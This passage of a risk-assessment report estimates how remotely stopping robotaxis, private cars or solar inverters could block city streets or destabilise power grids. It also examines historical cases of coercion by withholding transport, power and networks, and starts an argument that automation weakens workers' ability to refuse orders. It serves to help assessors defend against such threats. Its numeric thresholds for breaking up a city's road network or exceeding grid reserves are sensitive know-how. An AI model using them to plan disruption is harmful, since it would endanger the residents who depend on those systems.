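Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. They gave each street a probability of being blocked, based on its length and lanes, and closed streets at random with those probabilities. Then they checked which junctions a driver could still travel between.

With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces of the network broke off, and drivers could still reach nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere. Near 13, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size. Above about 20, almost every street was blocked.

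With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars on the whole island, more than 95% of the street links stayed open on average, but particular neighbourhoods could by chance be blocked much more heavily. In one run, 2,500 cars scattered at random blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

The 2,500 figure is specific to Manhattan, so an assessor elsewhere should use the density of 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane instead. The assessor needs to know how many moving vehicles the controller could stop and how many lane-kilometres of road the area has. A two-lane street 3 km long counts as 6 lane-kilometres. In an imaginary district with 500 lane-kilometres of road, that density would mean 6,500 stopped cars. This is only a first estimate, because a road network with fewer alternative routes than Manhattan's grid could break up at a lower density.

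#### Robotaxi fleets and private cars

Present robotaxi fleets are well short of this. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces figures credited to Bloomberg and Waymo for September 2026: more than 1,200 Waymos in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The San Francisco fleet is about half the size of the 2,500-car fleet in the Manhattan case, and it serves more than 330 square miles, whereas Manhattan covers about 23. Waymo therefore has around 4 cars per square mile in the San Francisco area, against nearly 110 in the Manhattan case. The gap is smaller downtown, because Waymo's cars cluster in busy districts, but it is still large.

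The gap will narrow as Waymo expands. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company intends to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. If the San Francisco area kept its present share of just under a third, it would have around 6,000 of the 20,000 cars. Spread over today's service area, that would still be a sixth of the density in the Manhattan case. For the next year or two, a robotaxi shutdown therefore threatens particular junctions, ramps and tunnels much more than a whole city's streets.

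Private cars are a bigger concern, because one manufacturer may be connected to far more of them. The four largest makers in New York State each accounted for about 10% of registered vehicles. Vivek and colleagues calculated that stopping one maker's cars at rush hour would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network, and stopping two makers' cars more than a 95% chance. If only 5% of all cars stopped, the chance was below 10%.

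These percentages describe the worst hour of the day. A density of 13 stopped cars per kilometre per lane is about 10% of the cars that could fit on Manhattan's streets, so stopping a tenth of the cars produces that density only when the streets are nearly full. In moderate traffic, someone would have to stop about 30% of them. The calculation also seems to count every registered vehicle of a make as reachable, including old ones with no modem. That overstated the number of reachable cars in 2019, but the assumption becomes more accurate each year as people replace their cars.

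A more important correction is to leave out cars that a command can only keep from starting. The model applies only to cars that stop while moving, and a car that can't leave its driveway blocks no traffic. An assessor should count such cars under lost service instead.

#### What the model leaves out

The model places stopped cars at random. Real cars cluster at junctions and in popular districts, and a deliberate shutdown need not be random, so the disruption could be worse than the model estimates. It could also be milder, because some driverless cars may be able to pull over, which the model does not account for.

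The model also covers only the first moments of a shutdown. In it, nobody tows a car, pushes one onto the pavement or drives round a blockage on the wrong side of the road, and the stopped cars never restart. It therefore cannot be used to estimate whether a city's streets would reopen in one hour or in twenty. An assessor would also need to know how many tow trucks are available, whether they could get through, and whether staff can move a stopped car by hand.

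The estimate also leaves out ordinary traffic jams. Cars queue behind a partly blocked road, and the queue can grow until it blocks the junction behind it. In separate simulations of a Manhattan-like grid, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slowed well before the streets were completely blocked. On their risk map, disruptive jams start at about 5 stopped cars per kilometre per lane. City planners concerned about ambulance access should use that lower number.

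### Lost service

The second effect is simpler to calculate:

*share of all trips lost = share of trips the fleet carries × share of those trips with no substitute*

In one hypothetical city, a fleet carries 2% of trips, and its passengers could make 90% of those some other way. A shutdown stops the other 10%, which is 0.2% of the city's trips. In a second hypothetical city, the fleet carries 60% of trips and half of those have a substitute, so a shutdown stops 30% of the city's trips. The second fleet's share of trips is 30 times the first's, but the share stopped by a shutdown is 150 times as large, because a smaller share of its trips have a substitute.

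Substitutes would probably become scarcer as a robotaxi fleet grows. People who can always get a cheap robotaxi have less reason to keep a car, bus routes lose passengers, and taxi drivers find other work. An assessor who combines today's substitutes with the fleet's share in five years would therefore underestimate how much a shutdown would stop.

The number of spare seats also limits how many trips other transport can replace. If people in the second city make a million trips a day, its buses, trams and remaining cars would have to absorb 300,000 extra trips to replace half of what the fleet carried. Nearly every passenger might truthfully say in a survey that they could take the bus, but the buses could not carry them all at once. A passenger survey therefore works only for a small fleet, because it would badly overstate how many passengers of a large one could switch. It is safer to ask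 the transport authority how many extra passengers it could carry on a weekday morning.

#### What the figures show for California

Reliable trip counts exist where a regulator requires them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses California Public Utilities Commission data to report about 51,000 Waymo rides a day in September 2026. Even if each of California's roughly 39 million people made only one trip a day, Waymo would carry about 0.13% of the state's trips. The share is certainly much higher in central San Francisco, and the city's transport agency should calculate that share rather than the statewide one.

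Unofficial estimates can be far off. Herger gives 1.4 million rides a month for the San Francisco Bay Area and extrapolates to about 4 million nationally. According to the regulator's data, all of California averaged roughly 1.28 million a month in July and August, so the Bay Area figure cannot be right for a typical month.

The same data give a rough idea of the effect of a partial withdrawal. While Waymo was keeping off California's freeways, its rides in the state fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to 315,000 in June. They averaged about 288,000 in July and August, then reached 357,000 in September, after freeway service had returned. This modest dip is consistent with most passengers accepting a slower route. But the fleet was growing throughout, summer demand may have been weak anyway, and rides stayed low in August although some cars were back on the freeways. The figures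 also count only the rides Waymo gave, so they don't show how many trips people abandoned and how many they made another way, such as by train.

#### Adding time, and adding the two effects together

Most people can put off a shopping trip for a day, but few can for a month. A dialysis patient can't wait even a few days for treatment. An assessor should therefore repeat the lost-trips calculation for an hour, a day and a week, and list separately the trips that cannot wait. Some substitutes improve over time as a city borrows buses, while others get worse as volunteers and overtime budgets run out.

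Blocked roads and lost service also compound each other, because passengers can't switch to a bus that is blocked by stopped robotaxis. A fleet that carries 2% of trips could prevent far more than 0.2% of trips if its cars stopped on the main bus routes. It makes sense to do the lost-trips calculation twice, once with the cars safely parked and once with them stopped wherever they were when the shutdown began.

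### What the average hides

Citywide averages are nearly useless for detecting selective denial. Suppose every operator in a city of a million people refuses to carry the same 100 residents, who travel as much as everyone else and have no other way to get about. Those residents lose all their trips, but the city loses only 0.01% of its trips, a twentieth of the loss from the smaller fleet above.

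| Invented case | Share of trips carried or refused | Share with no substitute | Loss across the city | Loss to a person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fleet shuts down | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | Usually a slower journey |
| Dominant fleet shuts down | 60% | 50% | 30% | About half of the trips made with the fleet, on average |
| Every operator refuses 100 people in a million | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | All trips |

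Competition between operators would normally protect these people, because someone refused by one could book with another. That protection disappears if the operators share a list, such as one of customers suspected of fraud or people the police want kept out of an area. For anyone on the list, four companies that all check it are effectively a single controller, even if they compete for other customers.

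Selective denial therefore needs a separate calculation for particular people. An assessor can write down a week of someone's actual journeys, cross out those that depend on an operator using the shared list, and see what is left. Someone with a car and a nearby shop loses little, but someone who cannot drive and lives beyond the last bus stop may be unable to get to work, a doctor or a polling station. This is worth doing for several people in different districts, including at least one wheelchair user, because a bus they cannot use should not count as a substitute.

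### Power under one supplier's control

An estimate for a power grid starts by comparing the power that one supplier could remove at once with the reserve that operators hold for sudden losses. If the loss is smaller than the reserve, most people should notice nothing, but if it is much larger, whole districts may lose power.

The fastest reserve in continental Europe is the frequency containment reserve. It typically acts within 30 seconds to keep the frequency from moving further, and slower reserves then bring it back to 50 hertz, according to the *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* puts the reserve at 3,000 megawatts in both directions, to cover a sudden surplus or shortage. The Italian energy regulator, ARERA (2025), says that amount matches the worst combination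 of outages the operators expected.

According to Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*, the operators replaced the old rule for calculating the reserve with a method based on probability in December 2025. The new method aims to cover imbalances likely to happen once in 20 years. The reserve must still cover at least the 3 GW loss, and the French power company EDF also describes 3 GW as a minimum in consultation replies published by ENTSO-E (2023). The national shares that ENTSO-E lists for 2025 add up to about 3.16 GW. An assessor can safely use 3 GW for continental Europe.

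The figure does not apply to other grids. Ireland and Northern Ireland share a separate grid, which held between 306 and 354 megawatts on average each month in 2025. A supplier whose equipment would have little effect in Germany could cause a serious problem on that grid.

A blackout does not begin as soon as a loss passes 3 GW. In 2023, two French nuclear plants tripped together, causing a loss of 2.66 GW, close to the full size of the reserve. SolarPower Europe reports that the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz, well above the level at which districts lose power. The grid evidently had some margin left that day, though it might have less if another large plant were already out of service.

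#### Why installed capacity overstates the loss

A solar installation's capacity is what it produces in ideal conditions, but a shutdown can remove only what it is producing at the time, which is nothing at night. According to SolarPower Europe, solar supplied 11% of Europe's electricity in 2024, or roughly 300 terawatt-hours. The 337 GW installed would have produced nearly ten times as much running at full power all year, so average output is about a tenth of capacity.

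Average output understates how much a shutdown could remove in sunny hours, though. If a supplier can reach 10 GW of connected inverters, shutting them down would remove 1 GW at average output, a third of the reserve. On a bright day, with the inverters running at 60%, it would remove 6 GW, twice the reserve. The assessor should get hourly output figures for the region and base the estimate on the sunniest hours of the year, ideally on a spring weekend, when demand is low and fewer conventional plants are running.

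Allowing for inverters running below full output matters for medium-sized makers but changes little for the largest. If Huawei can reach 70% of the inverters it has shipped to Europe, that is about 80 GW of capacity, which would exceed the 3 GW reserve at less than 4% of full output. On the same 70% assumption, SolarPower Europe counts seven makers able to reach more than 10 GW each and 13 able to reach more than 5 GW. Its rounded shipment figures give six and 12, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. A maker with 5 GW exceeds the reserve only when its inverters run above 60% of full output, which happens in daylight on some days of the year.

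#### Losses that the comparison misses

A grid with plenty of reserve can still fail, because reserve deals with frequency and a region can lose control of its voltage, as happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as blaming voltage control rather than renewables. Some rooftop solar units disconnected during the event because their protection reacted to the voltage. In simulations for SolarPower Europe, DNV found the European grid quite resilient to losing generation and was more concerned about sudden voltage changes. DNV withheld the details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how large a disturbance it considered. If a supplier's equipment totals less than 3 GW but most of it is in one region, the local grid operator would still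 have to run a voltage study to determine whether a shutdown could make the grid fail.

The comparison does not help in assessing selective denial. If an energy supplier used smart meters to cut off 1,000 homes, it would remove roughly a megawatt of demand, one three-thousandth of the reserve. The grid's frequency would barely change, so the assessor has to count the homes that lost power.

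## Judging whether withholding transport, power or networks makes people comply

A controller can stop a city's transport without making anyone there obey. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all the country's internet and mobile phones during protests, and President Hosni Mubarak lost office two weeks later. But China's courts get some debtors to pay by barring them from planes and high-speed trains. An assessor therefore has to estimate how people would respond to a shutdown as well as what it would stop.

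### What coercion needs

A threat to withhold a service gives the target a reason to comply only if four conditions hold. The target must know what the controller wants and believe that the controller will carry out the threat. It must be unable to avoid the loss by using a substitute. It must also expect compliance to end or prevent the loss.

A rough rule combines these conditions. A person has reason to give in when

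$$(p-q)\,C > V$$

- $p$ is the chance of losing the service after refusing.
- $q$ is the chance of losing it even after complying.
- $C$ is the cost of losing it, once the person has turned to any substitutes.
- $V$ is what compliance costs the person, in money, principle or pride.

Suppose losing a robotaxi account would cost someone €300 a month in other fares and lost time. She thinks the operator is 90% likely to close the account if she refuses a demand and 10% likely to close it even if she complies. Complying is then worth up to €240 a month to her. If a rival firm offers the same rides for €20 a month more, losing the account would cost her only €20 a month, and complying is worth only €16. If the operator closes accounts as often when customers comply as when they refuse, complying is worth nothing, however much she needs the rides. A lender that disables the cars of borrowers who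 have paid weakens its threat in the same way.

The rule has no symbol for the demand, but without a demand the target doesn't know what would lower the risk from $p$ to $q$. Few people calculate like this, and $V$ is hard to observe. A threat can even raise $V$, because giving in to a bully is humiliating. The rule still helps find the weakest part of a threat.

### Why threats work better on a few people than on everyone

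If a government cuts off a city's electricity until protests end, a resident who stays at home still has no power for as long as other people march, so her own obedience changes almost nothing. For her, $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal, even though the city as a whole could end the blackout by giving in. Selective denial avoids this problem by tying each person's service to their own behaviour. The controller can restore an account within minutes of its holder complying.

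A general shutdown also gives people who were never going to protest a grievance against whoever ordered it.

To deny service selectively, the controller has to know who its targets are, and anyone listed by mistake is punished despite having complied. Some people may not comply even when denied transport, because they care more about their cause. Denial also can't deter other people unless they hear about it, so a controller that wants to frighten a wider group has to give up some secrecy.

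### Penalties with a demand attached

Since 2013 China's Supreme People's Court has kept a public list of people who the courts believe could obey a judgment but haven't. Airlines and railways check buyers' identity numbers and refuse to sell plane or high-speed train tickets to anyone on the list. The ban normally lasts until the debtor pays or settles, after which the court is supposed to remove the name within days. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that people had been refused plane tickets 17.5 million times in 2018 under China's "social credit" penalties. That figure counts attempts to buy, not people, and includes penalties for other offences such as unpaid taxes.

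The travel ban meets all four conditions for coercion: the judgment states the demand, refusal is automatic, the identity check is hard to get round, and payment ends the penalty. Slower trains and coaches remain available, so the pressure is greatest on people who travel far for work. Chinese officials credit the penalties with persuading millions of people to meet their obligations. Some of them would have paid anyway, and people on the list also face restrictions on loans and spending, so the effect of the travel ban alone is unknown.

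Most people would accept that a court may press a debtor to pay, as they might accept a British supplier moving a customer in debt to a prepayment meter. But the same ticket check can enforce a much vaguer demand. Human Rights Watch reported that a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, could not buy a plane ticket home in 2016 because a court had judged a written apology insincere. Nobody can reliably prove sincerity the way a debtor can prove payment.

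Iran uses vehicle records to enforce its dress rules. In April 2023 police began using cameras to spot women in cars without a headscarf, then looking up the number plate and texting the registered owner a warning. Repeat offences could lead to an order to keep the car off the road for a set time, and then to confiscation. Police said in mid-June that they had sent nearly a million warnings, issued more than 133,000 orders and confiscated 2,000 vehicles.

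The demand was clear and the penalty was real, so this was coercion too. It also put pressure on people who had broken no dress rule. The owner who got the message might be the woman's father or a taxi driver, who then had a reason to tell her to cover her hair. Yet large numbers of women in Tehran kept appearing in public without a headscarf, and in December 2024 the authorities held back a stricter dress law. Nobody knows how many women covered their hair only in the car, which would have been enough to avoid the penalty.

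Iran's police did all this without immobilising any cars remotely. They relied on owners to obey a text message or on officers to seize the car, and 2,000 seizures in two months is few for a country with millions of cars. A government that could send commands directly to cars would not face that limit.

### Keeping people away from a protest

In April 2022 four rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped paying out savings. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. At the time, China required people to carry a health code on their phones, a coloured pass meant to control the spread of Covid, and a red code barred its holder from public transport and most public places. Chang and Luo reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (2022) that several depositors' codes had turned red when they scanned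 in at Zhengzhou's main station. The political scientist Patricia Thornton says the red codes kept them from leaving the station.

Communist Party investigators found that officials had given 1,317 depositors red health codes. Sixth Tone's *Henan bank depositors continue to worry about red health code* reports that 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, so the other 871 were elsewhere when their codes changed. Two senior members of the city's pandemic command made the decision and told three other people to carry it out, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. In a statement quoted by Asia Financial, the investigators said that the two had "decided without authorisation". Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post reported that the aim was to prevent a protest. All five were punished, and four of them were officials, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished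 in Henan health code scandal*.

The punishments didn't end the practice. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported that some depositors' codes had turned red again by 8 July, only weeks later. That month several thousand depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch. According to Thornton, police and men in white shirts beat many of them and put dozens in hospital, and red codes had kept many others away. The authorities then announced that they would start repaying depositors, smaller accounts first.

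For the people stuck at the station, the red codes were closer to force than to coercion, because nobody told them what would turn their codes green. The 871 elsewhere may have taken the change as a warning to stay at home, so for them it could have worked as coercion with an unspoken demand. The red codes probably made the protests smaller for a few weeks, but the depositors did not give up, and the large protest came before the repayments.

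The closure of railway stations in Hong Kong in 2019 is harder to classify. The MTR Corporation, the mostly government-owned company that runs the city's metro, carried protesters like any other passengers for much of that summer. In late August the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily accused it of helping "rioters" to travel. Within days, on 24 August, the company closed several stations near the route of a march in the Kwun Tong district before the march began, although police had permitted it. The closures typically lasted hours and affected everyone who lived or worked nearby.

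MTR said it was protecting passengers and staff. That was a reasonable concern, as there had already been violence in its stations, but the timing suggests that pressure from Beijing also mattered. If so, the company was the target of coercion, and passengers lost a service because it complied.

The closures made MTR a target. Protesters began calling it the party's railway and smashed ticket gates and cameras. On 4 October, after the government banned face masks at protests, they set fires and damaged stations across the city, and MTR closed the entire network that night and all the next day. The network partly reopened on 6 October and closed early for weeks afterwards. By then MTR plainly had property to protect. The protests continued, and a march on 8 December drew well over 100,000 people even by the police's count.

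### Protecting vehicles and enforcing curfews

Waymo's withdrawal from central Los Angeles in June 2025 looks similar on a map but has a much simpler explanation, which is that people were destroying its cars. They had set at least five on fire by the evening of Sunday 8 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests*. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, reported that a company representative put the number damaged at six or more. Analysts estimated that each car cost $150,000 to $200,000, so losing six would cost around $1 million. Police warned people to keep away because burning batteries release toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride.

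Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown on the Monday with guidance from the police, and by Friday 13 June it had extended the pause to the whole city. CBS News reported that organisers had planned dozens of "No Kings" protests across Southern California for the next day, and these went ahead. A pause limited to downtown would therefore not have kept the cars away from crowds.

This evidence is consistent with an effort to protect property. The closure followed the fires, covered the places where more seemed likely, and cost the company fares, and nobody attached a demand to it. The police guidance matters because riders would have seen the same message in the app if police had asked for the closure to keep protesters from getting downtown. A city should therefore require operators to record who requested a closure and why.

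American cities also withheld bicycles and scooters during the curfews that followed the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. In New York, Lyft's Citi Bike hire scheme stopped renting bicycles during curfew hours in the first week of June at the city's direction. Chicago's scheme also closed for a time, and scooter companies locked their fleets in several other cities. The closures applied to every customer, including night-shift workers whom the curfews exempted. New York's subway was already closing from 1am to 5am because of the pandemic, so those workers had few other ways home.

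A curfew is a demand, but withholding bicycles did little to coerce people into obeying it. People who went home on time gained nothing from the closure, and those who stayed out could walk. The closure may have made protests harder to reach, but it also made them harder to leave. Cities may have wanted to protect the equipment or keep people from riding after dark, and these motives are difficult to separate. Protesters stayed out past the curfew on several nights, and New York ended its curfew a day early.

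| Case | What people had to do | Could they avoid the cost? | Did complying bring relief? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's debtor list | Obey a court judgment | Partly, by slower trains or coaches | Yes | Coercion |
| Iran's vehicle orders | Wear a headscarf in the car | Partly, by leaving the car at home | It prevented further penalties | Coercion |
| Zhengzhou's red codes | Nobody said | Hardly | Unknown | Force at the station, perhaps coercion elsewhere |
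| Hong Kong's station closures | Nobody said | Often, by bus or on foot | No | Unclear in August, mostly protection of property by October |
| US bicycles and scooters | Be indoors by the curfew | Usually, on foot or by other transport | No | Unclear |
| Waymo in Los Angeles | Nothing | Yes, by other taxis or their own cars | There was nothing to comply with | Protection of property |

Coercion is clearest where a government had a list of named people or vehicles and told those affected what it wanted. The cases here show that selectively denying transport can be coercive, but they include no example yet of a controller using a driverless fleet this way. Waymo, the only operator among them with driverless vehicles, was not coercing anyone.

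### What happens to protests when the network goes down

Governments that shut down networks mostly want to stop protesters from organising, and they rarely offer to restore access to people who comply. The evidence therefore bears on whether a general shutdown suppresses activity a government dislikes, rather than whether people give in to a demand.

Egypt's shutdown of 28 January 2011 is the best-known case. After three days of unrest, the government cut internet and mobile networks in the early hours, and it restored the internet about five days later. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) compared 25 January, when the networks worked, with the 28th, using minute-by-minute accounts and dozens of emails that organisers sent before the first protest. Until the cut, the Cairo protests stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th they spread across the city, and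 by 6pm the police were overwhelmed and the government had called in the army. According to Slee (2011), who reviewed an earlier draft, Hassanpour counted eight protests in different parts of Cairo.

Hassanpour explains this with a model in which people join a protest once enough of those around them have joined. For example, a woman might join once half the people she hears from are protesting. Normally she hears from 20 people, 4 of them protesting, so she stays in. If a blackout means she hears from only 6 neighbours, including those 4, the share rises from 20% to 67% and she joins. The model can also predict the opposite. If the 4 protesters are friends across town she can no longer reach, the share falls to zero.

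Hassanpour also had research assistants survey people in Cairo about the blackout. He told IranWire's *Social Media, The Dictator's Friend or Foe?* (2013) that respondents repeatedly mentioned anger, anxiety and fear, and that many had gone out to find relatives or learn what was happening. Most thought the blackout had helped the movement. They answered after the revolution had succeeded, which may have affected their memories.

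The shutdown failed to stop the protests, but one day in one country can't settle whether it made them bigger. 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had already called for protests after midday prayers, so marches would have started from mosques all over Cairo with or without phones. The Crown Center for Middle East Studies at Brandeis University points to another reason the police lost control: in the early evening, residents attacked between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations. Slee found Hassanpour's explanation possible but was not convinced by it. Gerbaudo (2013), in *The ‘Kill Switch’ as ‘Suicide Switch’*, also argues that the blackout mobilised people.

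#### Evidence from more than one country

In *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020), Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo studied African countries that cut the internet or social media between January 2017 and early May 2019. They compared daily counts of peaceful demonstrations and riots before, during and after each shutdown, using ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. They found no strong or immediate effect on protest in either direction. Where a sustained series of protests came before the shutdown, protest usually either surged or continued much as before.

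In Ethiopia, the two days with the most simultaneous peaceful demonstrations in late 2017 were 29 November, before a social media shutdown began, and 19 December, after it had begun. Sudan disrupted social media for 68 days from December 2018, and protests against President Omar al-Bashir became more concentrated in the capital. The army removed Bashir in April 2019. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo stayed in power after a month of nightly internet cuts in 2016.

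Rydzak and colleagues say they did not set out to establish a statistical link. Governments tend to cut networks when they expect trouble, so a surge in unrest after a shutdown might have happened anyway. The study also left out shutdowns imposed before any protest had started, when they might work best. An earlier study by Rydzak found more rioting in Indian districts after local shutdowns than after protests where the network stayed on. That is a better comparison, but officials may still have cut networks where they already expected riots.

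Governments continue to shut down networks. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Conflict triggered 125 of them, and protests or political instability triggered 64. The report comes from Access Now, which campaigns against shutdowns, and its count is a minimum because some go unreported. The count is also a poor measure of how much service people lost, since one shutdown can include several cuts. Iraq's six shutdowns during exams, for example, included 36 separate nationwide cuts.

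The growing number of shutdowns shows that officials find them useful, but not that they make people comply. A government may want to hide what its police are doing, and a shutdown can help with that even if no protesters go home. In 2025, at least 70 shutdowns coincided with killings, torture or other grave abuses.

### Cutting off a country's power

Nobody has shut down a country's inverters to extract a concession, so the closest evidence comes from bombing. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, examined air campaigns from the First World War to the 1991 Gulf War. He gave the number of campaigns as 40 in a later article, *Hammer and Anvil*, while the university's description of the book has "over thirty". For each campaign, Pape asked whether the country under attack accepted the attacker's political demands and, if so, whether the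 bombing was the reason.

Pape concludes that hurting civilians is "rarely, if ever, effective", and that attackers succeed by defeating the other side's military plans. In Vietnam, American bombing killed more civilians and did more economic damage in 1965–68 than in 1972, but only the 1972 campaigns won any concessions. By then North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion, which aircraft could help to stop.

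Griffith's study of attacks on national power systems, written for the US Air Force, found that the attacks did not help win wars as planners had hoped, either by breaking morale or by putting pressure on leaders. In 2026, as President Trump threatened Iran's power plants, Pape wrote in Escalation Trap's *Why Trump’s Power-Grid Bombing Plan Risks Catastrophe* that collapsing a grid to turn people against their rulers "has never worked".

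The possible exception is Kosovo. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and its spokesman, Jamie Shea, boasted about the lights going out (Responsible Statecraft, 2023). Some of the bombs scattered conductive fibres that short-circuited power lines without destroying the plants. Crews could restore the supply fairly quickly, so this is the closest that bombing has come to switching power off and on. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, did give up Kosovo, but Pape thinks fear of a ground invasion is the better explanation.

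There are two reasons not to apply this record directly to remote shutdowns. The first is that surrendering does not quickly restore power after bombing. Pape estimates that a country needs weeks to replace ruined transformers and months to rebuild power plants. Someone who cut the power with a remote command can restore it within minutes, and can offer to do so in exchange for compliance.

A study of bombing campaigns also leaves out every threat that worked, because a country that gives in doesn't get bombed. *Does punishment work?* makes this argument about research on air power and recommends studying how the threat of bombing affects diplomacy. This is a strong objection to "it has never worked" as a claim about threats, but a weaker objection to the finding that people already under attack seldom give in.

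#### Ukraine's winter of blackouts

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's power grid in the winter of 2025–26, causing mass blackouts in freezing weather. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology regularly polled Ukrainians on how long they were prepared to endure the war.

| Survey | Ready to endure the war as long as necessary |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 62% |
| Late January 2026 | 65% |
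| Mid-February 2026 | 52% |
| Early March 2026 | 54% |
| April 2026 | 48% |
| July–August 2026 | 61% |

In January, 88% of Ukrainians surveyed thought that Russia was trying to force them to surrender by depriving them of heat and light, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainians grow skeptical about swift end to war, determined to fight on* (2026). Most rejected the demand. The share who rejected it then fell by 13 points in about three weeks, as UNN reported in *Every second Ukrainian is ready to endure the war* (2026), which is too large a drop to be chance in surveys of about 1,000 people. The pollsters suggested several reasons, including the winter's energy problems and the gloom of February, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Fewer Ukrainians now willing to endure war* (2026).

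Support for enduring the war had recovered by August. *Ukrainians' willingness to endure the war rebounds to 61%, KIIS poll finds* (Aris, 2026) also reports that 60% then considered it completely unacceptable to withdraw from the Donbas in return for Western security guarantees. In January, 52% had rejected a similar deal. A winter without reliable power may have worn people down for a few months, but it did not persuade them to accept what Russia wanted. Without a comparable group of Ukrainians who kept their electricity, nobody can separate the effect of the blackouts from that of other events in the war.

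Attacks on a power grid can benefit the attacker even if they don't make people comply. Responsible Statecraft quotes Barry Posen of MIT, who called an earlier round of attacks on Ukraine's grid "cunningly effective" because it diverted Ukraine's resources from preparing offensives. An assessor should count that effect as disruption.

### Whether backlash, cost and workarounds protect people

General shutdowns often provoke the people they hit, cost the controller money and leave room for workarounds. These are all reasons to doubt that control over infrastructure brings much power, and the evidence from Egypt, Sudan and Hong Kong supports them. But these limits protect people much less when the controller picks its targets carefully.

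Backlash depends on how many people lose access and whether they blame whoever controls the system. Zhengzhou's officials targeted 1,317 people in a city of more than 12 million, so few other residents would have noticed. The scheme became public because the depositors found one another online and went to the press. People with no shared cause and no way to contact one another might each have concluded that the app was broken.

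A controller loses less when it cuts off fewer people. A robotaxi company that refused 1,000 customers in a large city would lose almost nothing. African governments that shut down whole networks damage their own economies, and Rydzak and colleagues note that some have cut only mobile connections, which spares many businesses. According to Rosson and Anthonio, Togo slowed the internet from 9am to midnight for more than two months in 2025 rather than cutting it off completely.

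People can work around a cutoff only if they have a substitute that the controller can't reach. Activists in Africa have used satellite links, foreign SIM cards and virtual private networks, which hide where a user is connecting from, according to Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026). But Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 government cuts to satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024. In Zhengzhou there was no obvious way round a red code, because every station and bus checked the same system.

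A controller can also pretend a shutdown is a fault. Bongo blamed Gabon's cuts on a "jammed up" mobile network. Governments publicly acknowledged only 33% of the shutdowns linked to protests in 2025. But secrecy makes coercion harder, since people who think a car has broken down don't know they are supposed to do anything. A shutdown disguised as a fault is most useful for keeping someone away from a particular place on a particular day. To coerce someone, the controller has to give a hint that the target understands and outsiders can't prove.

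People may comply before anyone threatens them, and this possibility is the hardest to assess. A woman in Iran who covers her hair whenever she gets into a car never receives a warning by text message. A customer who suspects that the operator reports trips to the police may stop taking robotaxis to protests. If this works well, there are no refusals, no complaints and no cases to study, so the published record probably understates how effective selective denial can be. However, the absence of cases does not prove that people are complying in advance. Showing that requires evidence of changed behaviour, such as fewer trips to a mosque or a union office after a company starts sharing its records.

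The evidence gives little support to the fear that someone could make a whole population obey by switching off its transport or power. There is more evidence that a controller could pressure a few thousand people at a time, if they depend on the service and know what they have to do to keep it.

### Questions for judging a threat

An assessor can apply the four conditions to a particular controller and a particular group of people:

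1. What could the controller plausibly demand, and could the people affected prove that they had complied?
2. Can it cut off and restore service to one person, or only to a district or everyone?
3. What would each person lose after a day and after a month, once they had used their substitutes?
4. What would giving in cost them? People will pay a small debt much sooner than they will abandon a cause.
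5. Has the controller ever kept punishing people who had complied, by mistake or on purpose?
6. Would those affected know that the loss was deliberate, and could they find one another?
7. How much revenue or public support would the controller lose?
8. If a service has already closed, what happened just before, who asked for the closure, and did it cover more people or last longer than the stated danger required?

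## Finding out who could still refuse an order

A controller whose threats would work still needs someone to carry them out. In Zhengzhou, any of the three people told to turn depositors' health codes red could have refused. After an assessor has judged how the public would respond to a shutdown, they should look at the staff who would carry it out and how many of them the controller can now do without.

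### The argument about refusal

The worry that automation weakens refusal has four steps:

1. A ruler depends on people who drive trains, repair power lines, operate switches and deliver food.
2. Those people can refuse, and if enough of them do, the ruler cannot govern.
3. Automation lets fewer people do the same work.
4. A ruler with automated infrastructure therefore has fewer people to win over, and one check on power weakens.

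Workers can refuse by going on strike, which takes away a service the ruler needs, or by staying at work and declining one order, such as an instruction to cut off a district. A strike is not much use against a ruler who wants the service stopped. If a government orders a city's trams to stay in the depot, a drivers' strike helps keep them there.

### The strike against the Kapp Putsch

The usual historical example is a failed coup in Germany. Early on 13 March 1920, about 5,000 soldiers of the Ehrhardt Brigade, which the government had ordered to disband, marched into Berlin. Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor. The elected government fled, and its Social Democratic members called a general strike.

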